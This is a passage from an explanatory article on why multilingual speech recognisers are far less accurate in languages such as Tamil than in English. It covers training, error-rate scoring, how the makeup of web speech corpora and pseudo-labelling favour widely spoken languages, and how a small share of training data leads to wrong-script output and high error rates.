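# Unequal speech recognition accuracy across languages, and what language-balanced training does about it

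## How multilingual speech recognisers are trained and scored

Automatic speech recognition converts spoken language into written text. Dictation software, voice assistants and video captions depend on it. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) traces how its design changed. Engineers used to build a recogniser from separately trained parts: a model of the sounds, a dictionary of pronunciations and a model of which words tend to follow which. Most current systems replace these with a single neural network, which often handles dozens of languages.

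Multilingual speech recognisers do not handle all languages equally well. According to the *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026), Tencent's newest recogniser gets about one word in forty wrong on a standard test of read English. In *Polyglot-Lion*, Dang and Ngo (2026) ran Qwen3-ASR, an openly released model from Alibaba, on the Tamil version of that test and counted roughly three errors for every two words spoken. The usual correction is language-balanced training, in which developers train the network on recordings in smaller languages more often than their share of the data.

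### From sound to text

The standard multilingual speech recogniser has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes one example in detail, Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. The software cuts a recording into 30-second segments and measures the energy of the sound in each of 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. The encoder turns these measurements into a sequence of features, lists of numbers that each represent a short stretch of sound in the context of the sounds around it.

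The decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Each new token depends on the encoder's features and on the tokens already written. A mechanism known as attention gives most weight to the stretch of sound that matters for the next token. In symbols, if $x$ is the recording, $H$ the features that the encoder computes from it and $y_t$ the token at position $t$, the probability of a whole transcript of $T$ tokens is

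$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, H)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. The newest systems keep this formula. In the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), also from Alibaba, the decoder is a large language model, already trained on text, and a small adapter converts the encoder's features into a form which that model can take in.

Training starts from pairs of recordings and transcripts. For each pair, the network computes the probability of every token in the correct transcript, given the correct tokens before it. The training loss adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

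$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, H)$$

If the network gave the correct token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. If it gave a probability of 0.01, the token adds 4.6. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss, so that the correct transcript becomes more likely next time. In the simplest case it adjusts the encoder and decoder together, though developers sometimes hold one of them fixed for a stage. OpenAI repeated this step about a million times for the original Whisper models, with 256 audio segments in each step.

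This procedure is the same for every language. Tamil and English recordings pass through the same weights, and training on each adjusts those weights to fit its transcripts. The output text differs by language, and developers usually have the decoder begin by naming the language. Whisper has a special token for each of 99 languages and produces one of them before the transcript. Dang and Ngo, building a recogniser for Singapore's four official languages (English, Mandarin, Tamil and Malay), left the label out, partly because Singaporeans often switch languages mid-conversation.

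### Training stages and sources of transcripts

Developers train recognisers in stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses a very large, general collection of data. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of recordings, starting from a released model called the base model. According to the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba pretrained the encoder on about 40 million hours of speech, most of it Chinese and English, and later fine-tuned the complete recogniser on a much smaller multilingual set. Dang and Ngo used the result as their base model and fine-tuned it again on 783 hours of speech, about one fifty-thousandth of the amount used to pretrain the encoder. This took two days on a single graphics processor.

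Part of pretraining doesn't require transcripts. In one common method, developers hide stretches of a recording and train the encoder to predict what is missing. Tabrej and colleagues cite a model pretrained this way on 53,000 hours of untranscribed audio, which then needed only ten minutes of transcribed English to do well on a standard test. But training a model to output text always requires some transcripts, and these come from three kinds of source that differ greatly in quality.

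Human transcripts are the most reliable and the most expensive. Many public collections avoid the cost of listening and typing by recording people as they read written sentences aloud. The sentences serve as the transcripts, and other people check that each recording matches its sentence.

Online captions are far more plentiful than checked transcripts. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of web audio paired with the text that accompanied it. This approach is called weak supervision because nobody has checked the text. Radford and colleagues found that many captions were poor and wrote filters to remove the worst. One filter discarded text that another recogniser had probably produced, which often has no commas or no capital letters. A second filter kept an audio-caption pair for transcription only if both were in the same language.

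Large developers now deliberately produce the kind of machine transcripts that OpenAI tried to remove in 2022. A pseudo-label is a transcript written by an existing recogniser and treated as correct. All 40 million hours of audio used to train Qwen3-ASR's encoder have pseudo-labels. Tencent has several recognisers transcribe each recording, combines their outputs by voting and discards unreliable results. For Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR, Alibaba transcribed its data again with another recogniser and dropped any recording whose new transcript had an error rate above 30% when compared with the existing one.

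Pseudo-labelling requires a recogniser that already works in the language. Without one, the pseudo-labels will be full of mistakes, and a filter based on agreement will tend to discard the recordings altogether. The technique therefore helps Tamil much less than English, for which it makes good training data almost unlimited.

### Counting errors

The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with a correct reference transcript and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other. It counts substitutions ($S$, a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions ($D$, a spoken word missing from the output) and insertions ($I$, a word in the output that nobody spoke), and divides by the number of words actually spoken ($N$):

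$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a speaker says "the ferry leaves at seven tonight", which is six words, and the recogniser writes "the fairy leaves seven tonight".

| Spoken | the | ferry | leaves | at | seven | tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | the | fairy | leaves | – | seven | tonight |
| Error | | substitution | | deletion | | |

There are two errors in six words, so the WER is 2/6, or 33%.

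Now suppose the recogniser transcribes the same sentence as "thank you thank you thank you thank you". None of the eight words matches the six spoken ones, so six count as substitutions and two as insertions. That makes eight errors in six words, a WER of 133%. WER has no upper limit because a recogniser can insert any number of extra words. A blank transcript has six deletions and scores 100%, so by this measure an output with a WER above 100% is worse than no transcript.

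Radford and colleagues list among Whisper's remaining faults repeat loops, in which the decoder produces the same phrase over and over, and transcripts unrelated to the audio. Their software checks for loops by running file compression on the output, because repetitive text shrinks a great deal. If the text shrinks by a factor of more than 2.4, the decoder tries the segment again with some randomness in its choice of tokens.

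Mandarin is written without spaces between words, so a word count would depend on how someone divided the text. Researchers instead use the character error rate (CER), which applies the same formula to characters. They also use CER for comparisons across many scripts. CER is usually lower than WER because a wrong word often has some correct letters. In the first ferry sentence, two letters of "ferry" are wrong and both letters of "at" are missing. Ignoring spaces, that makes 4 errors in 28 letters, a CER of 14%, compared with a WER of 33%. WER penalises errors in Tamil more heavily than in English, because one wrong ending makes a whole long word count as an error, and that word may express what English would say in several.

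Scores also depend on how researchers tidy the text before scoring. Nearly everyone removes punctuation and capital letters, so that a missing comma does not count as an error. Radford and colleagues also replaced every character that the Unicode standard classes as a "mark" with a space in languages other than English. In Tamil script, most vowels after a consonant are marks. The rule splits தமிழ், the word for Tamil, into தம and ழ, and mistakes in the missing vowel do not count as errors. Radford and colleagues report a WER of 17.5% for their best model on a Tamil test where Dang and Ngo measured 66.9% for a later, smaller version of Whisper. The models differ, so the tidying rule may not account for the whole gap, but the two figures are not directly comparable.

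### What makes a language low-resource

A high-resource language has a lot of transcribed speech available for training, and a low-resource language has little. There is no agreed boundary between the two. Radford and colleagues say that most of Whisper's languages have under 1,000 hours, and a project that aims to serve a hundred languages may have a dozen hours for each.

Speech recognisers do not always support the most widely spoken languages. Qwen3-ASR supports 30 languages, including Danish, with some six million speakers, and Macedonian, with fewer still, but not Tamil, which has tens of millions of speakers in southern India, Sri Lanka, Singapore and elsewhere. Tamil also has a long written tradition and a film industry. Dang and Ngo gathered about 216 hours of public Tamil recordings from four collections for training.

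Whether the label fits also depends on the stage of training. Malay had only 59 hours in the same collection, compared with those 216, so it was the lower-resource language by that count. But Qwen3-ASR already supported Malay before this fine-tuning began, and the hours in a fine-tuning set don't indicate much about how much of a language the base model was trained on.

### The tests, and the trouble with averages

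Most of the figures for Tamil come from a few public test sets. FLEURS (Conneau, Ma and colleagues, 2022) contains about 12 hours of speech in each of 102 languages, recorded by native speakers reading translations of the same Wikipedia sentences. For Mozilla's Common Voice, volunteers read sentences aloud and other volunteers check the recordings. Two more sets come from OpenSLR, a website that hosts speech data. SLR65 has about seven hours of high-quality Tamil recordings from many speakers, and SLR127, the Indian Institute of Science's *IISc-MILE Tamil ASR Corpus*, has about 150 hours from 531 speakers in a noise-free setting. Each set keeps some recordings for training and others for testing. All the recordings are of people reading aloud, and ordinary conversation is usually harder to transcribe.

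Researchers often summarise a multilingual model's performance by averaging its error rates across tests. Dang and Ngo's results for the larger Qwen3-ASR model, before they fine-tuned it, show how this average can hide differences between tests.

| Language | Number of tests | Measure | Lowest and highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | WER | 2.3% and 6.2% |
| Mandarin | 4 | CER | 1.5% and 9.3% |
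| Malay | 2 | WER | 10.9% and 39.0% |
| Tamil | 4 | WER | 134.6% and 147.2% |
| Average of all 12 tests | | mixed | 53.8% |

The average error rate of 53.8% is misleading about all four languages, because the model is excellent in two, uneven in Malay and useless in Tamil. The average also depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. It weights every test equally, so Tamil contributes four of the twelve results, and the 41 minutes of test recordings in SLR65 count as much as the 17 hours in SLR127. Averaging within each language first and then across the four languages gives 44%.

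Here the failure is large enough to make the average look bad, but averaging over more languages makes such a failure harder to see. A model with an error rate of 10% in 29 languages and 140% in the thirtieth averages 14.3%, the same as a model that scores 14.3% in all thirty. Conneau and colleagues reported an average CER of 14.1% for their baseline over the 102 languages of FLEURS, but they also gave regional figures, which range from 9.9% for Eastern Europe to 24.6% for the group containing Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese and Korean.

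## Why speech collected from the web is mostly English and Mandarin

When OpenAI released Whisper in 2022, it published the number of hours of speech it had collected in each language. Radford and colleagues count 438,218 of the 680,000 hours as English speech with English captions. Another 125,739 hours pair speech in other languages with English captions, and OpenAI used them to teach the model to translate. That leaves about 117,000 hours of transcribed speech for 96 other languages. Chinese has 23,446 of those hours and Tamil has 136. Twenty-five languages have less than ten hours each, and 22 have none.

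Population explains little of this. The speaker numbers below are rough estimates and include people who use the language as a second one.

| Language | Speakers | Transcribed hours in Whisper's training data | Hours per million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5 billion | 438,218 | 290 |
| Catalan | 10 million | 1,883 | 190 |
| Chinese (speakers of Mandarin) | 1.2 billion | 23,446 | 20 |
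| Tamil | 85 million | 136 | 1.6 |
| Telugu | 95 million | 4.3 | 0.05 |
| Hindi | 600 million | 12 | 0.02 |

Whisper's training data included 14 times as many hours of transcribed Catalan as Tamil, although Catalan has far fewer speakers. Tamil still had more hours than any other Indian language on OpenAI's list, apart from English. Hindi had a little over a minute for every million speakers. Error rates tend to rise as the hours of training data fall.

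Speech posted online can be lost at several steps before developers can train a recogniser on it. Suppose someone in Madurai, in southern India, posts a ten-minute cooking video in Tamil on YouTube. A crawler (a program that finds and downloads web content) first has to reach the video. The video then needs a Tamil transcript, and the developer's software has to identify the language correctly and score the transcript highly enough to keep it.

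### Finding the video

English is the most common language on YouTube, but it is less dominant there than in Whisper's training data. For *Dialing for Videos*, McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) sampled YouTube by trying random video addresses, and ran the audio through language detection software. Among videos with a detectable language, 32% were in English, 10.5% in Hindi and 8% in Spanish, followed by Portuguese and Arabic, according to the research group's summary, *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023). These are shares of videos, not hours, and the software makes mistakes. Even so, YouTube's ratio of about three English videos to one in Hindi is far smaller than the ratio in Whisper's training data, which has 36,000 hours of transcribed English for every hour of Hindi.

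Collections that are not random samples can appear much more English. *MM-Soc* (2024), a benchmark for AI models that process social media, includes about two million YouTube videos. Only 16% of them state a language, and 85% of those are in English. The difference from the random sample probably comes partly from who fills in the language field and partly from how the researchers found the videos. A developer who used that field to select videos would lose most of the collection and be left with mostly English.

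Developers who want speech in many languages usually search the web for it. In *YODAS*, Li, Takamichi and colleagues (2024) describe building an open corpus of over 500,000 hours from YouTube videos with a Creative Commons licence, which permits reuse. Their crawler took its search terms from Wikipedia articles in many languages. English supplied more of these terms than any other language, so the crawler tried terms from less prominent languages first. But YouTube kept returning the same popular videos. To find more, Li and colleagues collected everything else on each channel the search had found, which would tend to add more speech in the languages the search had already favoured. English ended up with the most hours, followed by Spanish and Russian.

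A different search method gives a very different mix of languages. To build the successor corpus described in *YODAS v3*, Chen, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) made a separate list of search terms for each language from that language's Wikipedia. They removed the rarest terms and searched YouTube for recent uploads instead of the most relevant ones, because relevance favours videos that already have many views. The corpus contains 1.1 million hours in 147 languages. Arabic and Welsh have the most, with about 25,000 hours each, while Japanese has 21,000 and English has 17,000, less than 2% of the total. Seventy-three languages have more than 5,000 hours.

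If those labels are right, much of the English dominance in earlier corpora came from how developers searched. The labels are uncertain, though, because Chen and colleagues took each video's language from the locale YouTube reports; running language detection on so much audio would have cost too much. Welsh has fewer than a million speakers, and it would be surprising if they had posted more freely licensed speech than the entire English-speaking world. The corpus shows that a crawler can greatly reduce English's share, but it is weaker evidence of how much usable speech each smaller language has.

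### Getting a transcript in the right language

Even if the crawler finds the cooking video, most of the training described earlier can't use its audio without a transcript. Whisper's figures suggest that much Indian speech is excluded for this reason.

| Language | Hours with captions in the same language | Hours with English captions |
|---|---|---|
| German | 13,344 | 4,309 |
| Tamil | 136 | 1,484 |
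| Telugu | 4.3 | 987 |
| Hindi | 12 | 5,438 |

OpenAI found 11 times as much Tamil speech with English captions as with Tamil captions. For Hindi the ratio is about 450 to one. Presumably many Indians caption their videos to reach people who don't speak the language, while Germans more often caption for other Germans. A model can learn to translate Tamil speech from English captions, but it can't learn to transcribe Tamil from them because they contain no Tamil text.

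YouTube can also generate captions automatically, which for a long time widened the gap between languages. In a crawl that ran until July 2023, Li and colleagues collected 86,400 hours of speech with captions supplied by uploaders, in 140 languages, and almost four times as many hours with automatic captions, in at most 20 languages. At that time, YouTube had no automatic captions for Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, among other languages.

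Coverage has since grown, and most of *YODAS v3* relies on automatic captions. Uploaders' own captions make up 3.7% of it, down from 20% of the previous version. Chen and colleagues suggest that people have stopped writing captions because the automatic ones are now good enough. If so, the web's supply of human transcripts is shrinking relative to its audio, and developers depend increasingly on how well YouTube's recogniser handles each language.

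### Identifying the language

Even if the cook typed careful Tamil captions, they could fail OpenAI's check that the speech and captions were in the same language. One program guessed the language of the audio, and another guessed the language of the text. When the guesses differed, Radford and colleagues kept the pair only if the captions were in English, as an example of translation.

A mistake by the audio detector can therefore remove an accurate transcript. OpenAI had fine-tuned its detector on VoxLingua107, a collection of speech in 107 languages. Detectors trained on that collection tend to confuse certain languages, including Hindi and Urdu, which sound much alike in everyday conversation but use different scripts. If the detector mistakes Hindi speech for Urdu, the software treats accurate Hindi captions as a mismatch and drops the audio-transcript pair. This may partly explain why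 Hindi ended up with only 12 hours.

Language detectors also mislabel other speech as small languages. Whisper's translation data appeared to contain 8,263 hours of Welsh, more than French, Spanish or Russian. Radford and colleagues found that most of this was English speech with English captions. The detector had labelled the speech as Welsh, so the software classed it as translation from Welsh. Whisper's training data had only 73 hours of transcribed Welsh. The translation data also lists 1,614 hours of Latin, which is hard to explain except as the same kind of error. Some of the Hindi and Tamil speech with English captions could be mislabelled too, although 5,438 hours is more plausible for Hindi, one of the most common languages on YouTube.

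Li and colleagues had little success with language detection software and mostly inferred the language from the captions. If a video had captions in only one language, they assumed the speech was in that language too. If it had captions in different languages, they kept the audio without a transcript. These unlabelled recordings make up 144,174 hours, a quarter of the corpus. If the cook in Madurai had added English captions alongside the Tamil ones, the transcript would probably have been lost. With English captions alone, the video would have gone into the English data, at least until a later filter detected that the words did not match the audio.

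In *GigaAM Multilingual*, Kuzmenko, Maximenko and colleagues (2026) used a more careful method to identify the languages in two million hours of audio held by the Russian company SaluteDevices. Their software cut each recording into one-minute pieces, removed the parts without speech and predicted the language of each remaining fragment. It then labeled the whole recording by a vote among these predictions. If the winning language's share of the vote or the detector's average confidence fell below 0.7, the software marked the recording as uncertain but kept it under its most likely language. Keeping doubtful recordings is fairly safe because the company used this audio for pretraining without transcripts, where the language label only affects how often a recording appears.

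### Filtering the transcripts

Captions on the web can fail to match the speech even when they are in the right language. Some describe a scene or note that music is playing, and others cover only part of the speech or appear at the wrong moment. Developers can't check millions of hours by hand, so they use filters, which tend to work best in widely spoken languages.

OpenAI's test for missing capital letters, for example, can't show whether a person or a machine wrote a Tamil caption, because Tamil script has no capitals. As a more general check, OpenAI staff calculated an early Whisper model's error rate on each source of data and inspected the sources by hand, starting with large ones that had high error rates. A high error rate can mean that the captions are bad or that the model performs poorly in that language, and someone has to read the captions to tell which. Because the inspection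 started with large sources, bad captions in small languages were more likely to escape notice.

For *YODAS*, Li and colleagues used an existing speech model to score how well each caption matched its audio, and they trained only on captions with good scores. Stricter cutoffs improved the recogniser until they began to exclude useful examples. Chen and colleagues tried a similar filter on *YODAS v3* and found that six of the seven languages they tested did best without filtering by score. They think YouTube's captions have improved enough since the earlier crawl to make it unnecessary. However, they tested only English, German, French, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian and Vietnamese, which recognisers already handle well, so it is still unclear whether captions in languages like Tamil are equally usable.

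### When existing recognisers write the transcripts

Large developers avoid the shortage of captions by generating transcripts themselves. Alibaba's *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) describes a corpus of tens of millions of hours of audio, only some of it transcribed. The company labelled the audio by running several recognisers on it, including Whisper and two of its own. For a later stage of training, it selected about three million hours of higher quality, using three recognisers to evaluate the transcripts. Such pseudo-labels remove the need for captions, but producing them for a language such as Tamil requires recognisers that can already transcribe it.

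Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose two recognisers have word error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, all their errors are wrong words, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will then agree on a word only when both get it right, so the share of words on which they disagree is about

$$d = 1 - (1 - e_1)(1 - e_2)$$

If two recognisers each have an error rate of 5% in a language, they disagree on about 10% of the words, so most recordings in that language would pass the 30% limit on disagreement that Alibaba set for Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR. If each has an error rate of about 16%, the typical recording is right at the limit. If each has an error rate of 67%, like the version of Whisper that Dang and Ngo tested on Tamil, they would disagree on 89% of the words, and nearly every recording would be discarded.

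In practice, mistakes are related, because mumbled speech confuses every recogniser and systems trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. When two recognisers write the same wrong word, the filter counts it as agreement, and the next model learns the error as if it were correct. A developer could relax the limit to keep more Tamil, but that would also let through more of the errors the filter is meant to catch.

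Direct evidence from English shows that training on poor machine transcripts can make a speech recognition model worse. Li and colleagues trained one model on 100,000 short clips with uploaders' captions and another on the same number with YouTube's automatic captions. The first had a character error rate of 14.9% and the second 32.3%. The difference came from missing text, with deletions accounting for 7.5 points of the first model's error rate and 26.6 points of the second's. The second model had apparently learned to leave words out. The captions dated from 2023 or earlier, and English is YouTube's best-supplied language.

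The result is a feedback loop. A recogniser that handles English well can label millions of hours of English, which help to train a better recogniser, which labels the next collection more accurately. In a language it handles badly, the developer either discards most of the labels or trains on bad ones, so the next recogniser improves little. The search for a model's weak spots can also favour languages that recognisers already handle well. To find difficult examples for Fun-ASR, Alibaba looked for recordings on which three outside recognisers agreed to within 5% while Fun-ASR's transcript differed by more than 10%. This method will find almost nothing in a language where the outside recognisers rarely agree, however badly Fun-ASR performs.

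The loop follows from how these pipelines work, but its size is uncertain. Measuring it would require comparing, for each language, the hours of speech a developer collected with the hours that remained after labelling. A developer can escape the loop by starting a language off with new human transcripts.

### Where Mandarin's share comes from

The collection stages help explain why so much of the speech is English, but not Mandarin's share, which varies greatly from one corpus to another.

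| Corpus | Built in | Hours | Main languages | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | US | 680,000 | English 64%; Chinese 3% | Radford and colleagues |
| YODAS | US and Japan | 566,000 | English, Spanish, Russian | Li and colleagues |
| YODAS v3 | US and Japan | 1.1 million | Arabic, Welsh, Japanese, English, each about 2% | Chen and colleagues |
| Fun-ASR | China | tens of millions | Chinese and English (transcribed part) | *Fun-ASR Technical Report* |
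| Qwen3-ASR | China | about 40 million | Chinese and English | *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* |
| GigaAM | Russia | 2 million | probably Russian, then English | Kuzmenko and colleagues |

The percentages for Whisper cover only speech with captions in the same language. Chinese ranks second in that part of the data, but English has 19 times as many hours. In YODAS, Mandarin ranks tenth by hours of speech with captions from uploaders, behind Turkish and Indonesian, and it was not among the five most common languages in the random sample of YouTube. Only the two corpora from Alibaba have Chinese as a main language.

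YouTube is a poor guide to how much Mandarin is online, because China blocks it and most Chinese video is on domestic platforms. A crawler built around YouTube misses nearly all of that video, while a Chinese company is well placed to collect it. The web as a whole may therefore have plenty of Mandarin, but it will make up a large share of a training corpus only if the developer has access to Chinese sources and a commercial reason to use them. Some of Alibaba's audio may not come from the public web. The *Fun-ASR Technical Report* lists the fields the audio covers, such as e-commerce, finance and education, but does not explain how the company obtained it.

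Alibaba's choice of languages also reflects its priorities. Qwen3-ASR supports 30 languages plus 22 Chinese dialects and regional accents, but Hindi is the only Indian language among the 30. In a short final stage of training on about 50,000 recordings, Chinese and English together make up 35% of the data, and the other languages together make up another 35%. By then the model has already acquired most of its ability to recognize speech.

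GigaAM is a useful comparison because it is a large corpus from a company that is neither American nor Chinese. Kuzmenko and colleagues grouped its languages by which ones tend to occur in the same recordings. The five groups make up 60%, 27%, 8%, 3% and 2% of the audio. The largest almost certainly contains Russian and the next largest English, because errors in those languages rose when the researchers trained on less of the corresponding group. Russian, the developer's home language, seems to have taken the place that Mandarin has in Alibaba's data, with English still near the top. This suggests that Mandarin does not dominate speech on the web in general.

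Central Asian languages make up 8% of the audio, including Kazakh, Kyrgyz and Uzbek, whose recognition the company wanted to improve. That is 160,000 of the two million hours, more than all the transcribed speech that OpenAI had for Whisper in languages other than English. OpenAI lists 12 hours of Kazakh, 20 minutes of Uzbek and no Kyrgyz. The comparison overstates GigaAM's advantage because its 160,000 hours are untranscribed, but it shows that a language can be almost absent from one company's corpus and plentiful in another's.

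Transcripts were much harder for the Russian team to find. They took long recordings that already came with text, aligned the text with the audio, and kept the segments where the text roughly matched the output of an early version of their own recogniser. This gave them 324 hours of Kyrgyz and nine hours of Kazakh.

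## How a small share of training becomes a high error rate

### Hours and errors

The number of transcribed hours that Whisper had in a language predicts its error rate in that language fairly well. Radford and colleagues plotted the two against each other on logarithmic scales, using WER on FLEURS, and the languages fell close to a straight line. The squared correlation was 0.83, which means that the line accounts for 83% of the variation in the logarithm of WER. From its slope they estimated that WER halves for every 16-fold increase in training data. If $h$ is the number of hours and $c$ a constant that is the same for every language, this amounts to

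$$\mathrm{WER} \approx c\,h^{-1/4}$$

because the fourth root of 16 is 2.

German and Catalan fit the rule well. Whisper was trained on 13,344 hours of transcribed German and had a WER of 4.5% in that language. The German training data was about 7.1 times the 1,883 hours for Catalan. The fourth root of 7.1 is 1.63, so the rule predicts a WER of 4.5 × 1.63 = 7.3% for Catalan, which is what Radford and colleagues measured.

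If the rule holds, each further halving of WER requires far more training data than the last. Tamil, with 136 hours and a WER of 17.5%, would need about 2,200 hours to reach 8.8% and about 35,000 hours to reach 4.4%, which is close to Whisper's WER in English.

Some languages lie a long way from the line. The predictions below all start from the German result.

| Language | Transcribed hours | Predicted error rate | Measured error rate |
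|---|---|---|---|
| English | 438,218 | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| Chinese (counted in characters) | 23,446 | 3.9% | 14.7% |
| Catalan | 1,883 | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Tamil | 136 | 14.2% | 17.5% |
| Welsh | 73 | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Hindi | 12 | 26.0% | 21.5% |
| Telugu | 4.3 | 33.6% | 99.0% |

English probably doesn't match its predicted error rate because there is little left to improve. Radford and colleagues found that extra data and larger models helped English less and less as Whisper approached human accuracy. They single out Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean as doing much worse than expected. These languages have their own scripts and are only distantly related to the European languages that dominate the training data. Radford and colleagues suggest that such languages may gain less from what the model learns in other languages, that Whisper's text units may suit them badly, or that their data may differ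 in quality.

Linguistic distance can't be the whole explanation. Tamil and Telugu are both Dravidian languages of southern India, so they are about equally far from English, but Tamil lies close to the line and Telugu is far from it. Telugu isn't especially hard to recognise, either. In *Improving Universal Access to Modern Speech Technology*, Bartelds reproduces FLEURS results for MMS, a recogniser that Meta built for more than 1,100 languages. MMS has a WER of 22.1% in Telugu. With a separate language model, its WER is 13.6%, slightly lower than in Tamil with the same setup.

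Data quality clearly matters in Whisper's other task, translation into English. The squared correlation between hours of training data and accuracy is only 0.24 for that task, which Radford and colleagues attribute partly to mislabelled audio, such as the English speech filed as Welsh. Bad captions are also a greater risk for a language with four hours of transcripts, because a few poor videos could make up much of its data.

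The line compares different languages, so it does not show what would happen if someone collected 16 times as much Tamil. Languages with plenty of speech online also tend to be European and to use the Latin alphabet, both of which probably help. Radford and colleagues tested the effect of more data more directly by training a medium-sized model on random fractions of their dataset. When the total grew 16-fold, from 3,405 to 54,486 hours, the average WER across languages fell from 92.4% to 36.4%, a larger drop than the rule predicts. The remaining 12.5-fold increase, to the full 681,070 hours, lowered it only to 29.2%. More data therefore reduces errors, but not at a constant rate. The data for every language grew together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of Tamil's own hours from that of the other languages' hours.

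### What a small share does to training

Hours affect the network through the training loss. With several languages, the loss becomes a weighted sum:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{\ell} p_\ell \, L_\ell(\theta), \qquad p_\ell = \frac{n_\ell}{\sum_k n_k}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L_\ell$ for the average loss on examples in language $\ell$, and $n_\ell$ for the amount of data in that language. The shares $p_\ell$ come from natural sampling, which draws examples from each language in proportion to $n_\ell$, so each language influences how the weights change according to its share.

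Suppose a language makes up 0.1% of the data. With 256 audio segments in each step, as for the original Whisper models, the average step contains about a quarter of a segment in that language. The chance that a step contains any at all is

$$1 - 0.999^{256} \approx 0.23$$

In the other 77% of steps, the network's weights change without any data from the language. When the language does appear, it usually supplies one of the 256 segments, while English supplies about 165.

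Most of Whisper's languages each make up far less than 0.1% of the training data. Transcribed Tamil makes up 0.02% and appears in about one training step in 20, while transcribed Telugu appears in about one in 620. OpenAI used 1,024 segments per step for the later version of Whisper whose error rates appear above, so a rare language appeared in more of the steps, but its average share of each step was no larger.

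The weights also determine which trade-offs lower the total loss. Whisper was trained on about 3,200 times as much transcribed English as Tamil. An adjustment that lowers the average English loss by 0.001 therefore lowers the total unless it raises the average Tamil loss by more than about 3.2, which would be an enormous deterioration. Many adjustments help both languages, because their recordings share sounds and background noises. The ratio matters when the two languages compete for the model's capacity.

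A rare language loses a little ground even in steps where it does not appear. Before the decoder picks a token, the network gives every token $k$ in the vocabulary a score $z_k$ and converts the scores into probabilities $q_k$. The derivative of the loss with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = q_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y_t]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Tamil tokens are never correct in an English transcript, so every English example pushes their scores down slightly. This teaches the network how common each token is, and it falls back on that knowledge when the audio is unclear.

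The same formula partly protects rare languages. The push on the correct token's score is 0.01 when the network gives that token a probability of 0.99, and 0.99 when it gives a probability of 0.01. A Tamil token the network gets badly wrong therefore has about 99 times as much effect on its own score as an English token the network already predicts well. This is one reason a language with 0.02% of the data can still reach a WER of 17.5%.

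### Wrong languages, wrong scripts and extra words

If training has only weakly connected a language's sounds to its letters, the decoder relies more on the text it has already written and on how common each token is in general. It can then produce fluent text in a better-represented language. Early mistakes tend to persist because each token becomes context for the next. If the first token names Hindi, or the first word is in Hindi script, more Hindi becomes likely. On FLEURS, Whisper got this initial choice of language wrong in 19.7% of recordings, counting only the 82 languages for which it had training data.

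Rahman (2026), in *Script collapse in multilingual ASR*, measured how often recognisers use the wrong writing system. The study tested ten models on ten languages and calculated the share of characters in each transcript that were in the correct script. That share was below 10% in 21 of the 100 model-language pairs and above 90% in most of the others, so a model usually uses the correct script for a language either nearly always or hardly ever.

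Whisper models accounted for 20 of the 21 failures, even though Rahman had specified the language to transcribe. Smaller Whisper models often wrote Indian languages in Latin letters. Whisper large-v2, the version with the error rates above, wrote Bengali almost entirely in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The newer large-v3 wrote less than 1% of its Malayalam in the correct script, although Malayalam is closely related to Tamil. Tamil always came out in Tamil script, so 136 hours of training audio seem to be enough to prevent this failure.

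A model that transcribes speech in the wrong script may still be able to write the right one. Rahman asked Gemma 4 E2B, a small general-purpose model from Google, to transcribe Urdu speech in its original language. The model tended to treat the speech as Hindi. Only 6.5% of the characters were in the Perso-Arabic script that Urdu uses, and most of the rest were in Devanagari, which Hindi uses. When the prompt named the language and the script, the Perso-Arabic share rose to 97%.

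Writing in the wrong script brings the WER to 100%, since no word can match, but it takes extra words to go higher. If $C$ is the number of words that the recogniser gets right, then every other spoken word is either a substitution or a deletion, so $S + D = N - C$ and

$$\mathrm{WER} = 1 + \frac{I - C}{N}$$

The WER therefore exceeds 100% exactly when the recogniser inserts more words than it gets right. Whisper large-v2's WER on Bengali was 113%, which means it inserted at least 13 words for every 100 spoken. The smallest Whisper model reached 458% on Somali by repeating short phrases, inserting at least 358 words for every 100 spoken. Its output was almost all in the correct alphabet, so checking only the script would have missed the problem.

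Qwen3-ASR's WER of 135% to 147% on Tamil means that it inserted at least 35 words for every 100 spoken. Loops could produce these insertions, but a simpler explanation is that Tamil words are long, and a decoder that writes their sounds as words of another language may produce two or three short words for each. The character error rate (CER) supports this. *BuzzASR* (Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues, 2026) reports a CER of 97.7% for Qwen3-ASR on two Tamil tests combined. By the same formula, a CER just below 100% means that the recogniser inserted slightly fewer characters than it got right. If it got few characters right, it also inserted few, so the transcripts were about the right length but split into too many words. Frequent loops would have made them much longer.

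### How text units divide Tamil words

Whisper's vocabulary is another possible source of errors. Computers store text as bytes, and the software that builds such a vocabulary starts with the 256 possible byte values as its units. It finds the most common pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text, adds that pair as a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size, about 50,000 for Whisper. A Tamil character takes three bytes, compared with one for an English letter. If the sample is mostly English and other European languages, nearly all the new units come from words in those languages, and words in other scripts remain split into small pieces.

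Singh and colleagues counted the units Whisper needs per word and compared the counts with those from a vocabulary of the same size built for each language alone.

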